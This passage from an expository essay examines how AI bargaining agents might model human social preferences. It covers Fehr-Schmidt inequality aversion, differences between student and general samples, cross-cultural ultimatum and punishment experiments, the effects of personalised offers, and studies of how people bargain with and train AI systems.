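where W is the utility of the money gained at stakes v. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which also depends on the relevant norms n and on how closely others are watching, s. A participant knows that researchers will study her choices, so s is unusually high, while v is usually low. People also volunteer for experiments and can choose only from the actions that the experimenter offers.

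List studied sports card dealers both in a laboratory game and in their actual market. In the game, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money. This kind of generosity largely disappeared in the market, where buyers couldn't easily check quality.

Stakes are a particular problem for the Fehr-Schmidt function because it predicts that they don't affect choices. Doubling every payoff doubles the utility of every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. A responder with an α of 0.5 who rejects $2 out of $10 should therefore also reject $2,000 out of $10,000. Adding the logit rule makes the problem worse, because the predicted rejection rate then rises with the stakes. With μ = 1, she rejects $2 out of $10 73% of the time, but rejects $20 out of $100 more than 99.9% of the time, because the larger difference in utility makes errors less likely.

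Larger totals meant fewer rejections in the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011) raised the total from 20 to 20,000 rupees in villages in India and found that rejections of low offers approached zero at the highest stakes. Much social behaviour persists at high stakes, as in the experiments with up to $10,000, but people may accept a share worth months of income even if they would refuse the same share in a small game. An agent that negotiates a house sale shouldn't take its α from games over $10.

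Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, compared people's choices in several games with what they did in the field when they had a chance to help someone, and with what they said they had done in the past. Choices in the games explained both poorly. Whether someone helps on a single occasion may depend on things like whether they are in a hurry, so even a good measure of preferences wouldn't predict it very well.

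Fehr and Charness argue that a proper measure of social preferences should use many choices with different costs and benefits, and should exclude the influence of beliefs and other preferences. A single dictator or trust game doesn't meet this standard. Their argument is a fair defence of the idea that people have social preferences, but it is less helpful to an agent that has seen only a few of a person's choices, all influenced by her beliefs.

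Some behaviour outside the laboratory persists. Fehr and Charness cite a study by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, who recorded people's voluntary contributions of money and labour to a real public good at four points over six years and found significant positive correlations between contributions at different times. Fehr and Charness also think preferences are stable enough for employers to gain by screening applicants for them. But an employer can gain on average over many hires while still misjudging many applicants. An agent dealing with one supplier would probably learn more from how she behaved in similar deals, at similar stakes, than from her choices in a laboratory game.

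## When the sample or the average misrepresents a population

An agent that makes offers to thousands of strangers can't study each of them first, so it has to rely on measurements of other people. These can mislead it in three ways. The participants may be unlike the people the agent deals with. A researcher may have reduced a varied group to one average set of parameters that describes nobody in it. Or the utility function may lack a motive that some people have, so that the researcher mistakes the resulting behaviour for random error or attributes it to the wrong parameter. Recruiting more participants of the same kind doesn't solve any of these problems.

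### Students and the public

The top five economics journals published 24 papers on social preferences between 2000 and 2010, and only four reported experiments on anyone other than students, according to a count cited in *Social Preferences Across Subject Pools* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024).

Fehr and Charness collected studies that sorted people into types with the equality equivalence test, in which participants choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal alternative. Suppose the equal split is 10 units each and the alternative gives the other person 15. Someone who takes the equal split even when the alternative would pay her 11 gives up a unit to avoid being behind, so her α is above 0.25. Someone who takes the alternative when it pays her only 9 gives up a unit to help someone who will end up ahead of her, so her α is negative. Choices in which the alternative puts the participant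 ahead measure β in the same way.

| Type | Five student samples | Four broad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Envious or spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

The student samples come from Austria, Germany and Poland, and the broad ones from Denmark, Germany and the US. Only Germany has both. Of 280 German students, 9% were inequality averse and 58% were selfish. In a panel of 2,794 people from the wider German population, 65% were inequality averse and 5% were selfish. A designer who tested only the students would expect more than half of the people the agent deals with to be selfish, when the true figure might be one in 20.

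The figures for altruism are less clear. Fehr and Charness conclude that altruists are more common among students (37% on average) than in the broad samples (19%). But the 19% seems to weight each sample by its size, and it counts the large German panel twice, for 2016 and 2018. Giving the three countries equal weight raises the average to about 29%, and Denmark's 47% is higher than the share in three of the five student samples.

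The estimated share of selfish people also depends on the method. Studies that use an algorithm to group similar people classify 15–33% of broad samples as predominantly selfish. In Denmark the algorithm gave 33%, while the equality equivalence test gave 20% in a different sample. The algorithm found no separate envious group, so it classified some envious people as selfish.

Epper and colleagues gave the same 12 tasks to 815 Swiss residents and 65 students in Zurich. Participants could pay to raise another person's payoff in some tasks and to lower it in others. The algorithm classed 51% of the residents as inequality averse, 34% as altruistic and 15% as selfish. It classed 55% of the students as selfish and the rest as altruistic. Bruhin and colleagues had also found no inequality-averse type among Zurich students, but their tasks never offered equal payoffs. Almost no student chose mainly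 to equalise payoffs even in Epper and colleagues' tasks, where equal payoffs were possible.

The sample of 65 students is small. The students also took part in a laboratory, while the residents took part online, and each point was worth less to the students. Epper and colleagues doubt that these differences matter, and the five student samples in the table support this view, since inequality aversion is also rare in all five.

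It is harder to say why students differ. Epper and colleagues found that aversion to inequality rises with age, that higher education among young people lowers it further, and that income makes no difference. Other experiments, reported by Fehr and Charness, suggest that age is only part of the answer. In these, 40% of Berkeley undergraduates, 32% of Yale law students and 28% of American medical students put almost no weight on another person's payoff, compared with 16% of American adults both under and over 40 and 15% of physicians. Physicians are highly educated, so education alone can't explain the gap either. These experiments show a difference in selfishness but can't show one in envy, because participants could never pay to lower another person's payoff.

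Students also give less in ordinary dictator games. A representative American sample gave 39%, while Caltech undergraduates gave 14%. In Norway, men and women in a representative sample gave 40% and 42%, while male and female students gave 23% and 32%. An early version of the Norwegian study, *Social Preferences in the Lab* (2011), reports that students and the representative sample also weighed moral motives differently. The use of student samples may explain most of the gap between the typical gift of 20% in the literature and the 43% that Kovacs and colleagues found in six national samples, since the American and Norwegian representative samples also gave about 40%.

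*Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences* is more reassuring about students. Students who had given more to an unrelated charity appeal were no more likely to sign up for experiments, so volunteers don't seem to be kinder than other students. In a trust game, students and members of the public behaved similarly, although the students repaid less. But trusting also depends on beliefs, so people with different preferences can make similar choices. A designer can probably use students to find out whether a pattern such as repaying trust exists, but the evidence for using them to estimate how many people have a high α is much weaker.

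### Fifteen populations and sixteen cities

Even a representative sample of one country can be a poor guide to people elsewhere. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) ran bargaining and punishment games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Samburu herders in Kenya and residents of Missouri. The stake was a day's local wage. In the ultimatum game, proposers made offers in steps of 10%, and responders decided in advance which offers they would accept.

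In every population, more people rejected an offer the further it fell below half, but rejection rates varied widely between populations. Overall, 56.5% of people rejected an offer of 10%. In five populations fewer than 15% rejected it, and in four more than 60% did. Henrich and colleagues calculated that the offer that would have earned a proposer the most money on average was 10% in eight populations and 50% in two. If an agent used the 10% offer from one of the eight in one of the two, at least 44% of people would reject it, because with fewer rejections, offering 10% would earn more than offering half.

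Sex, age, education, household size, income and wealth together accounted for about 16% of the variation in the lowest offer people would accept, while the population a person belonged to accounted for 34% by itself.

In another game, a dictator divided a stake with a second player while a third player watched, holding a separate sum worth half the stake. The third player could give up a fifth of her money to take 30% of the stake from the dictator. If the dictator gave nothing, the Fehr-Schmidt function implies that she pays when α + β/2 is above 1, which is true of 40% of people in the 1999 calibration. The share who actually paid ranged from about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane of Bolivia to over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya.

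A designer could accommodate all these results by fitting new parameters for each population, but rejections of generous offers are harder to accommodate. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers above half, and they did so more often as the offers became more generous. In two populations, about half of the responders or more rejected an offer of the whole sum. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, these responders must have a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out as implausible. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation, since participants had to answer test questions correctly before they played. Perhaps people suspected a proposer who seemed too generous, or didn't want to be in his debt. The function has no term for either motive, and an agent that used it would predict that raising its offer could never lead to rejection.

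*In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported an earlier round of experiments in 15 small-scale societies. Pure self-interest explained behaviour in none of them. People cooperated more in societies where they bought and sold more in markets and where daily life rewarded cooperation more. People may therefore bring the habits of their everyday dealings into the game, and a model's parameters could shift as an economy changes.

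In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found another motive that the standard function omits. In 16 cities, 1,120 undergraduates played the four-player public-goods game with a 40% return. Groups stayed fixed for ten rounds, and each player received 20 tokens per round. In one version, players could also punish one another by spending one token to cut someone's earnings by three.

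In every city, people punished those who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they punished those who had contributed the same or more just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call punishing equal or higher contributors antisocial punishment. Where it was common, people contributed less. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston, and across the 16 cities their rank correlation with antisocial punishment was −0.90. Here are four of the cities, with average contributions out of 20.

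| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Before anyone punishes, a low contributor has more money than a high contributor. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β, a player never pays to reduce the earnings of someone who has less than she does, unless perhaps she expects to lose so much in punishment that she will fall behind. A negative β, which represents spite, would allow it, but spite may not be the motive. Players punished antisocially more often after others had punished them in the previous round, which looks like revenge. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders and hostility to outsiders as possible motives.

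These motives call for different responses. If revenge is the cause, an agent in the group could avoid provoking it by not punishing free riders. If people enjoy being ahead, that wouldn't help. Fehr and Schmidt had left out people who like being ahead, even though one of the games they studied was a public-goods game with punishment. In Athens or Muscat, a model without any form of antisocial punishment would have badly overestimated the benefits of letting people punish.

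Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. But all the participants were students, so the results describe undergraduates in Boston and Muscat rather than Americans and Omanis in general.

Newer work covers more countries in less detail. Almås and colleagues studied fairness ideals in 60 countries, and other researchers have looked for national patterns in published experiments. Nunnari and Pozzi found that participants in France, Italy, Spain and Turkey disliked being ahead more than those in the US and northern Europe did. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, report that a country's individualism predicts behaviour in the dictator game, after controlling for its economic development and population diversity. They warn against applying a national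 average to individuals, especially in countries as varied as India. They also found that only 25 of 103 meta-analyses in seven journals considered where the experiments took place, so there is little evidence for setting an agent's parameters by country.

### One offer for four kinds of people

To see how much money these errors can lose, suppose an agent wants only money for its principal and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to each person it meets. The people follow the 1999 calibration, in which 30% accept anything (α = 0), 30% want at least 25% of the sum (α = 0.5), 30% want at least a third (α = 1) and 10% want at least 44% (α = 4). An agent that knows this distribution offers everyone one third, as the selfish proposer did. Since 90% accept, it earns 0.60 of the sum on average.

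Suppose the designer instead fits a single average person. The mean α is 0.85, although nobody in this population has that value. The agent offers 31.5%, the least that a person with an α of 0.85 would accept. People with an α of 1 want about two cents more on the dollar, so they now refuse along with those whose α is 4. Only 60% accept, and the agent earns 0.41, nearly a third less than if it had offered the extra two cents.

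Using the median α instead would hardly help. It is 0.5, so the agent would offer 25%, 40% of people would refuse, and the agent would earn 0.45. In a real population the lowest acceptable offers would be more spread out, and an agent that missed by two points would seldom lose this much. But its best offer would still depend on how many people accept each amount, which can't be worked out from an average α.

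Both sides lose money when a deal fails. With 100 people and a dollar at stake in each deal, the one-third offer creates $90, of which the principal gets $60 and the responders get $30. The 31.5% offer creates only $60, of which the principal gets $41 and the responders get $19. The principal therefore loses $19 and the responders lose $11. People with an α of 1 lose $10 of that $11, because they would have received 33 cents each and now get nothing.

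An unrepresentative sample can shift more of the cost onto the responders. Suppose the agent knows its sample perfectly, but the shares are 30, 30, 30 and 10% in the sample and 10, 20, 30 and 40% in the population it serves. These figures are invented, but a designer who has tested students could plausibly err in this direction. The agent offers one third, 40% refuse and it earns 0.40. Everyone would have accepted 44%, and the agent would have earned 0.56. For every 100 people, the lower offer leaves the principal $16 worse off and the responders $24 worse off. People with an α of 4, whom the sample underrepresented, bear $18 of that $24.

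The fitted function does not measure this harm. The smallest share that a person with an α of 4 will accept is 44%, so the function gives her a utility of zero whether she accepts that share or gets nothing. An agent that measured her welfare by that function would conclude that the failed deal had not harmed her, though she is 44 cents poorer.

The agent can detect this error from refusals. In 20 offers it expects two refusals and gets about eight. If its model were right, the chance of eight or more would be below one in a thousand. An agent that makes many similar offers and counts the refusals should correct itself quickly, but the first people it deals with will still get offers that are too low. It gets no such warning when it offers too much, because everyone accepts, and it learns nothing from refusals if nobody has told it to track them.

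### The risk of an accurate model

If the agent knows each person's α, it can offer each one the smallest share she will accept, and nobody refuses. Economists call this perfect price discrimination. The agent keeps everything with the 30% whose α is 0, 75% with the next group, 67% with the next and 56% with the most envious. Its average share rises from 60% to 78%.

Accuracy prevents failed deals, and the people with an α of 4, who got nothing under the one-third offer, now get 44 cents each. But the people with an α of 0 go from 33 cents to nothing, and those with an α of 0.5 go from 33 cents to 25. The agent offers more to people who would resent a bad deal more, so the most easy-going people get the least. Measured by the Fehr-Schmidt function, nobody gains from dealing with the agent, because every offer leaves the person indifferent between accepting and refusing.

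Assuming that a person is kind can cost her even more than assuming she is indifferent. The strongly altruistic students in Zurich had an α of −0.159. Taken literally, this implies that such a person would pay up to 23 cents for a deal that gave the other side $1.23. She probably would not be this generous toward a company's software, but an agent that took the estimate at face value might ask her to pay.

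The agent doesn't need to know people very well to profit from tailoring its offers. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the other three types, it still earns more than 0.60 as long as it identifies a person's type correctly about 56% of the time. It gives away some money when it overestimates the smallest offer a person will accept. Some people will also lose a deal because the agent thought they were more easy-going than they are and offered too little.

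### Mixtures, weights and limits

The simplest remedy for a misleading average is to keep the distribution. In the example, an agent that works with four types instead of one mean earns 0.60 instead of 0.41. Each type is still an average of the people in it, though. Andreoni and Miller sorted their students into selfish people, egalitarians and people who maximise the total, but only 43% fitted a type perfectly. Those who fitted the selfish type imperfectly put an average weight of 0.24 on the other person's payoff, so many of them would probably have given money away if giving had been cheap.

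Reweighting is a common remedy for an unrepresentative sample. If a group makes up 10% of the sample and 30% of the population, each of its members counts three times. This works only if the people in the sample resemble the rest of their group, and a student sample contains hardly any 60-year-olds to reweight. In Kerschbamer's sample of 92 students, about 11 were inequality averse. To match the 51% of Swiss residents in that group, each would have to count more than four times, and about half of the estimate would depend on 11 people. The designer would also need to know the 51% figure beforehand. In the Zurich sample that Epper and colleagues studied, the inequality-averse group had no members, so reweighting could not recover it.

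Weights based on age, education and income would correct even less for differences between societies, since these characteristics explained so little in the study by Henrich and colleagues. It is better to test the people concerned, even briefly, and to make taking part easy. *Self-Selection and Variations in the Laboratory Measurement of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2012) describes an experiment at a residential training programme for truck drivers, where 91% of the trainees the researchers approached took part. Any simulated participants used to fill the gaps also need checking against real people.

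If a designer can't tell which distribution is right, the agent can allow for both. Suppose it assigns probability q to the more envious population in the example. Offering one third then earns 0.60 − 0.20q on average, while offering 44% earns 0.56 with either population. The higher offer is better once q is above about 22%. It earns four cents on the dollar less if the population is the less envious one, but 16 cents more if it is the more envious one.

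Published estimates of the mean α vary widely. Nunnari and Pozzi mention an earlier review of four studies in which it ranged from 0.31 to 1.89. A person with the lower value would accept as little as 19% of the money, while a person with the higher value would want at least 40%.

An agent that is uncertain about α and β can still miss a motive, because every parameter value it considers belongs to the same function. A designer can check for missing motives by looking for choices that the function rules out, such as rejecting an offer of 80% of the money or punishing the most generous member of a group. If these choices are common and people understood the rules, the function needs another term.

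None of these remedies prevents exploitation, and better estimates make it easier. Preventing exploitation requires limiting what the agent may do with its estimates. The table compares four policies for the population in the 1999 calibration. The middle columns show what each type receives from a deal worth one dollar.

| Policy | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 4 | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
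| 31.5% to everyone | $0.31 | $0.31 | refuses | refuses | $0.41 |
| One third to everyone | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 | refuses | $0.60 |
| Smallest share each will accept | $0.00 | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.44 | $0.78 |
| One third, or more where needed | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.33 | $0.44 | $0.66 |

A ban on personalised offers would bring back the one-third offer and protect easy-going people, but it would shut out the most envious people again. The last policy sets a floor and lets the agent personalise its offers only above it. Compared with offering everyone one third, this policy leaves nobody worse off and benefits both the agent and the most envious people. The agent would earn more without the floor, so it won't adopt this policy unless its designer, principal or a regulator requires it.

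The floor has to be set at a sensible level. At 50%, the agent would earn 50 cents and have no reason to personalise. At 10%, people with an α of 0 would get 10 cents and everyone else would get the same as with no floor.

Personalised offers also give people a reason to hide their willingness to accept low offers. Once they realise that the agent pays more to those who refuse, they can refuse a few offers they would have been happy with, which makes the agent overestimate their α. A person with an α of 0 gains 44 cents by passing for someone with an α of 4 if there is no floor, but only 11 cents if the floor is one third.

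## Predicting a person who bargains with an agent

An agent that deals with the same person more than once can learn from her choices. It starts with each preference type's share of the population as the probability that she is that type, and updates these probabilities as she accepts or refuses offers. It then calculates how likely she is to accept each offer it could make next and how much that offer would earn on average.

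### Learning from a refusal

Suppose an agent wants only money and proposes how to split $10 with a person in whole dollars. It believes 90% of people have an α of 0, 10% have an α of 1, and both types follow the logit rule with μ = 1. An offer of $2 is worth 2 to someone with an α of 0, who accepts it 88% of the time. Because the offer leaves the person $6 behind the agent, it is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to someone with an α of 1, who accepts it only 2% of the time. The last two columns of the table show what the agent expects to earn from each offer before it has seen the person choose, and after the person has refused $2.

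| Offer | Accepts if α = 0 | Accepts if α = 1 | Expected earnings at first | After she refuses $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 88% | 2% | $6.36 | $3.75 |
| $3 | 95% | 27% | $6.19 | $4.38 |
| $4 | 98% | 88% | $5.83 | $5.60 |
| $5 | 99% | 99% | $4.97 | $4.97 |

The agent offers $2 and she refuses. The probability of meeting someone with an α of 0 who refuses by mistake is 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.107. The probability of meeting someone with an α of 1 who refuses is 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.098. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her α is 1 is now 0.098/(0.107 + 0.098), or 48%, so the agent's best offer in their next deal is $4. If she had accepted, the probability would have fallen to 0.2%, so the agent would have offered $2 again.

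The result depends heavily on the error model. With μ = 2, people with an α of 0 would refuse $2 by mistake only 2% of the time, and the same refusal would raise the probability to 86%. An agent that overestimates how consistent people are will infer too much from one refusal. The calculation also assumes that she judges each offer on its own. If she is still annoyed about the $2 when the next offer arrives, or refused it to get a better one, the agent has misread her.

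People seem to learn about each other in a similar way, but without sorting each other into types. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), students watched other players choose between two allocations and predicted their next choices. Some of these players were computer programs with fixed preferences. A model in which students gradually revised their estimates of continuous parameters, such as altruism and envy, matched their predictions better than models with discrete types. An agent doesn't have to copy this, since a model with three types predicted the Zurich students' choices in trust games about as well as individual estimates did. The students in *Inferring Hidden Motives* were unpaid, which may be why 16% of those who played with other people appeared to put a negative weight on their own payoff.

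### A negotiation game with strangers

Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, built an agent that chose its offers using a fitted function, and tested it on people it had not played before. The test used Colored Trails, a board game in which a player gives up a tile of the matching colour for each square she enters. She scores 100 points for reaching the goal square and 5 for each tile left over, and loses 10 for each square between her and the goal. Each point was worth one cent. One player, the allocator, proposes an exchange of tiles, and the other, the deliberator, accepts or refuses. The game resembles an ultimatum game, except that there are many possible deals and, after a refusal, both players still score whatever they can with their original tiles.

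The agent predicts the deliberator's answer from four terms. The table shows these terms for two offers in one of the games. Without a deal, the allocator would have scored 75 and the deliberator 150.

| Term | Offer giving the allocator 180 and the deliberator 155 | Offer giving each 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberator's own gain | 5 | 20 |
| Joint gain | 110 | 115 |
| Deliberator's final lead | −25 | 0 |
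| Deliberator's gain minus allocator's gain | −100 | −75 |

The utility of a deal, u, is a weighted sum of the four terms, each rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The probability of acceptance is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is the logit rule with a refusal worth zero. The second offer is better on every term, so anyone with positive weights prefers it. In the experiment, one person refused the first offer and another accepted the second. The Fehr-Schmidt function could also explain the refusal. The first offer turns a lead of 75 into a deficit of 25, so a deliberator who doesn't mind being ahead refuses it if her α is above 0.2.

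To learn the weights, Gal and colleagues had 32 people play 192 games against each other, then alternated between two steps. In the first, they used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each type was to have made each decision. In the second, they adjusted each type's weights to fit the decisions it had probably made, and updated the types' shares. With two types, the estimated shares were 36% and 63%. Both types put a lot of weight on the joint gain, but the first also cared about finishing ahead and the second about gaining more from the trade than the allocator. A third type had almost no members, so the agent used two.

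Gal and colleagues interpreted a single set of weights fitted to everyone as describing a highly competitive person who would hurt the other player to do better, but they considered both of the two types partly altruistic. These descriptions deserve some caution because, before rescaling, the joint gain plus the difference between the two players' gains always equals twice the deliberator's own gain. Quite different weights on those three terms can therefore give similar predictions, so the agent can predict well even if the weights don't measure separate motives well.

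In the test, ten new people played 21 games, each repeated with four different allocators. One allocator was a human, and another was the agent, which proposed the exchange with the highest expected score for itself. The other two were programs. The equilibrium program proposed the best exchange for itself that left the deliberator no worse off than with no deal. The Nash bargaining program proposed the exchange with the largest product of the two players' gains, and made no offer if they couldn't both gain.

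| Allocator | Total score | Accepted | Refused | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with learned weights | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Humans | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining program | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Equilibrium program | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The agent averaged 137 points per game and the humans 116. It earned more even though people refused more of its offers, partly because it asked for favours. In one game, the allocator would have scored 45 without a deal and the deliberator 170. The agent proposed an exchange that gave them 70 and 150, and the deliberator agreed to help. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, she would agree only if her β were above 0.44, because she gives up 20 points to shrink her lead by 45. The agent asked for this kind of favour four times and people always agreed, although the training data contained only one example.

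This evidence is encouraging but limited. The agent's advantage over the equilibrium program was statistically significant at the 5% level, but its advantage over humans was significant only at the 10% level. The agent also didn't learn about individuals, unlike in the $10 example. It used the same type shares for every deliberator, and it was trained as though each of a person's decisions came from a different person.

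### Repeated dealings and traffic

In 2007 Gal and Pfeffer extended the approach to people who negotiate over several rounds. Their model included how far people reward past actions or retaliate for them, and what they expect their own actions to lead to later. Azaria (2022), in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, cites this work as an example of a common method, in which designers fit a fixed model of human behaviour and then find the agent that does best against it. He objects that people adapt to the agent, so the agent does worse than the model predicts. For example, if a self-driving car stops for anyone who seems about to cross a highway, more people may start crossing highways.

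One of Azaria's remedies is to test the agent on a new group of people, refit the model to what they do and repeat. He warns that both sides may end up behaving selfishly.

Driving gave researchers another use for these models. In 2019 Schwarting and colleagues used social value orientation to predict what human drivers would do around a self-driving car. They represented a driver's orientation as an angle, φ:

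U = cos φ × (her own reward) + sin φ × (the other driver's reward)

A selfish driver has an angle φ of 0°, and one who cares equally about both drivers has an angle of 45°. Suppose letting a car merge delays a driver by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. She lets it in if 5 sin φ is greater than 2 cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 22°. A self-driving car can estimate φ from how she moves and use it to predict whether she will make room. Schwarting and colleagues reported that this improved predictions of drivers' movements. The estimate is useful for the next few seconds, but it may not describe a lasting preference, because a generous driver who is late for work could look selfish.

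Researchers later studied whether drivers treat automated cars as they treat each other. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* describes a simulator experiment in which participants were told that the automated cars drove defensively. Participants valued their options differently depending on whether the other car had a human driver. The difference appeared in their brain activity but only partly in their driving. Other studies cited in the paper suggest that people take advantage of automated cars when they know that the cars avoid risk. A model fitted to how people treat human drivers could therefore overestimate how often people will give way to automated cars.

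### When people know they are bargaining with AI

Gal and colleagues let participants think that all their opponents were human, because they expected people to behave differently towards computers. Weights learned from these participants may not apply to people who bargain with an agent that identifies itself as a machine.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) compares how people bargain with human and AI opponents in an experiment at the University of Osaka. The 78 participants were split into three groups of 26. One group bargained with each other, and the other two bargained with an agent running on GPT-5.4. Each participant played ten rounds, with 100 points to divide in each round. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, she made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, he made a final offer. With each further offer,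 a point fell to 60% of its previous value for the first player and 40% for the second.

Selfish players would agree immediately. The first player could demand all 100 points at the last stage, which are worth as much to him as 60 points one stage earlier. The second player would therefore offer him 60 and keep 40, which are worth as much to her as 16 points at the first stage. The first player would therefore open by offering her 16, but almost no first players offered that amount.

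In the third group, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent earned in a game against somebody else, instead of her own earnings. The points an AI earned could therefore benefit another participant.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings could benefit a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a human | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
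| Opening offers below 50 that humans accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other. They may have cared less about it, or they may have expected it to accept less. They were about as willing to accept low offers from the AI as from people, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points in either direction if every decision were independent, and it is probably larger because each person made several decisions.

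In the second group, all 18 refusals of the AI's opening offers lost the participant points, judging by her own counteroffer, compared with 11 of 15 refusals between humans. This difference could be due to the AI's repetitive offers rather than to people punishing the AI more harshly. The AI opened with 40 in 128 of 130 games, and a participant could not gain by refusing 40, because even keeping all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to her.

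Responders accepted more often in the third group, where an AI made the offer for somebody else's benefit. Refusing a human's low offer punishes the person who chose it, but refusing the AI's offer hurts a person who chose nothing. If responders had only disliked another person being ahead, they should have refused the AI about as often as they refused human proposers. The result fits better with the idea that people refuse low offers to punish whoever made them.

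Another possible explanation, however, is that some participants accepted out of self-interest. Fu and colleagues told participants that their own payment might depend on the AI agent's earnings, but didn't explicitly say that the AI's points could go to someone else. If a participant thought this meant the AI she was bargaining with, she could have expected accepting to raise her own payment.

### People who know they are training an AI

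A designer needs new data to adjust a function for AI opponents, but people may choose differently if they know what the data is for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people responded to ultimatum offers from humans or an AI. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit themselves. They still did this when they repeated the task later, even though the researchers told them their responses would no longer train an AI.

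Two experiments in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), show how this worked. Participants responded online to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and received a bonus of 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Those who thought they were training an AI refused more of the $1 to $3 offers than those who did not. In the second experiment, some participants learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. They refused low offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, so they were not just trying to get better offers later.

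Participants in the training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the control group did not, so some of the extra refusals may have come from feeling watched. Levitt and List had argued that this feeling makes people behave more morally.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants thought they were training an AI to respond to offers, including ones they might make themselves in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. They refused unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that the participants were relying on intuition. But a person who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have refused them.

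Suppose a woman has an α of 0.5 and would normally accept $3 out of $10, but refuses it in order to train an AI. An agent that treated this as an ordinary refusal would conclude that her α was above 0.75. That estimate would poorly predict what she would accept in an ordinary deal, but it may be a good indication of how she wants an AI to treat people.

A designer could estimate the size of the effect by telling only some participants that their choices will train an AI, but people who have trained one before may still behave differently. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which AI systems learn from human behaviour and then change it, which changes the data that later systems learn from.

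### Which parameters to refit

The guilt parameter, β, is the most likely to be wrong. *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) found that people tend to feel less guilty about making unfair offers to an AI than to a human. An earlier paper, *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015), states a similar conclusion in its title. People also gave more money to a human than to a computer in an experiment reported in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* (de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch). *Behavioral economics for AI-augmented scenarios* (Tuloisela, 2024), a bachelor's thesis reviewing the literature, cites a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues which found that people exploit benevolent AI for selfish gain.

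A lower β can turn a cooperative person into an uncooperative one. Suppose two players get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who expects cooperation will cooperate if 70 is more than 100 − 100β, which is true when β is above 0.3. If her β is 0.4 towards people but 0.1 towards machines, she cooperates with a person and defects against an agent. An agent that predicted her choice with a β of 0.4 would cooperate and get nothing, when it could have had 30 by defecting.

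The envy parameter, α, also needs refitting, but it is unclear whether it should rise or fall. Treiman and colleagues (2023) report that most earlier studies found people accepted unfair offers more often from an AI or computer than from a human, but their own experiments found no significant difference. Borthakur and colleagues (2025), cited by Fu and colleagues, found that people refused disadvantageous offers more often from an AI than from a human, but refused advantageous ones less often, which suggests more envy and less guilt towards machines. Results may differ partly because researchers presented the opponent in different ways, from an actor sitting across the table to an outline on a screen.

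A designer should therefore measure α with the agent that people will actually face. This takes more participants than the Osaka experiment had. If 86% of people accept an offer from a human and 76% accept it from an AI, an experimenter would need about 240 people per group, making one decision each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Both parameters may also depend on who gets the money. In Osaka, the beneficiary was another participant, and people may be less considerate when the agent works for a large company. The designer should fit the function separately for each kind of beneficiary and tell participants plainly who the beneficiary is.

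Reciprocity needs a separate test, because people may blame an AI less than a person for the same offer, or may blame the company behind it. An experimenter could repeat the 8/2 game with an AI proposer. If people refused 8/2 equally often whether the AI could have offered 5 each or had no alternative, they would not be holding its choice against it.

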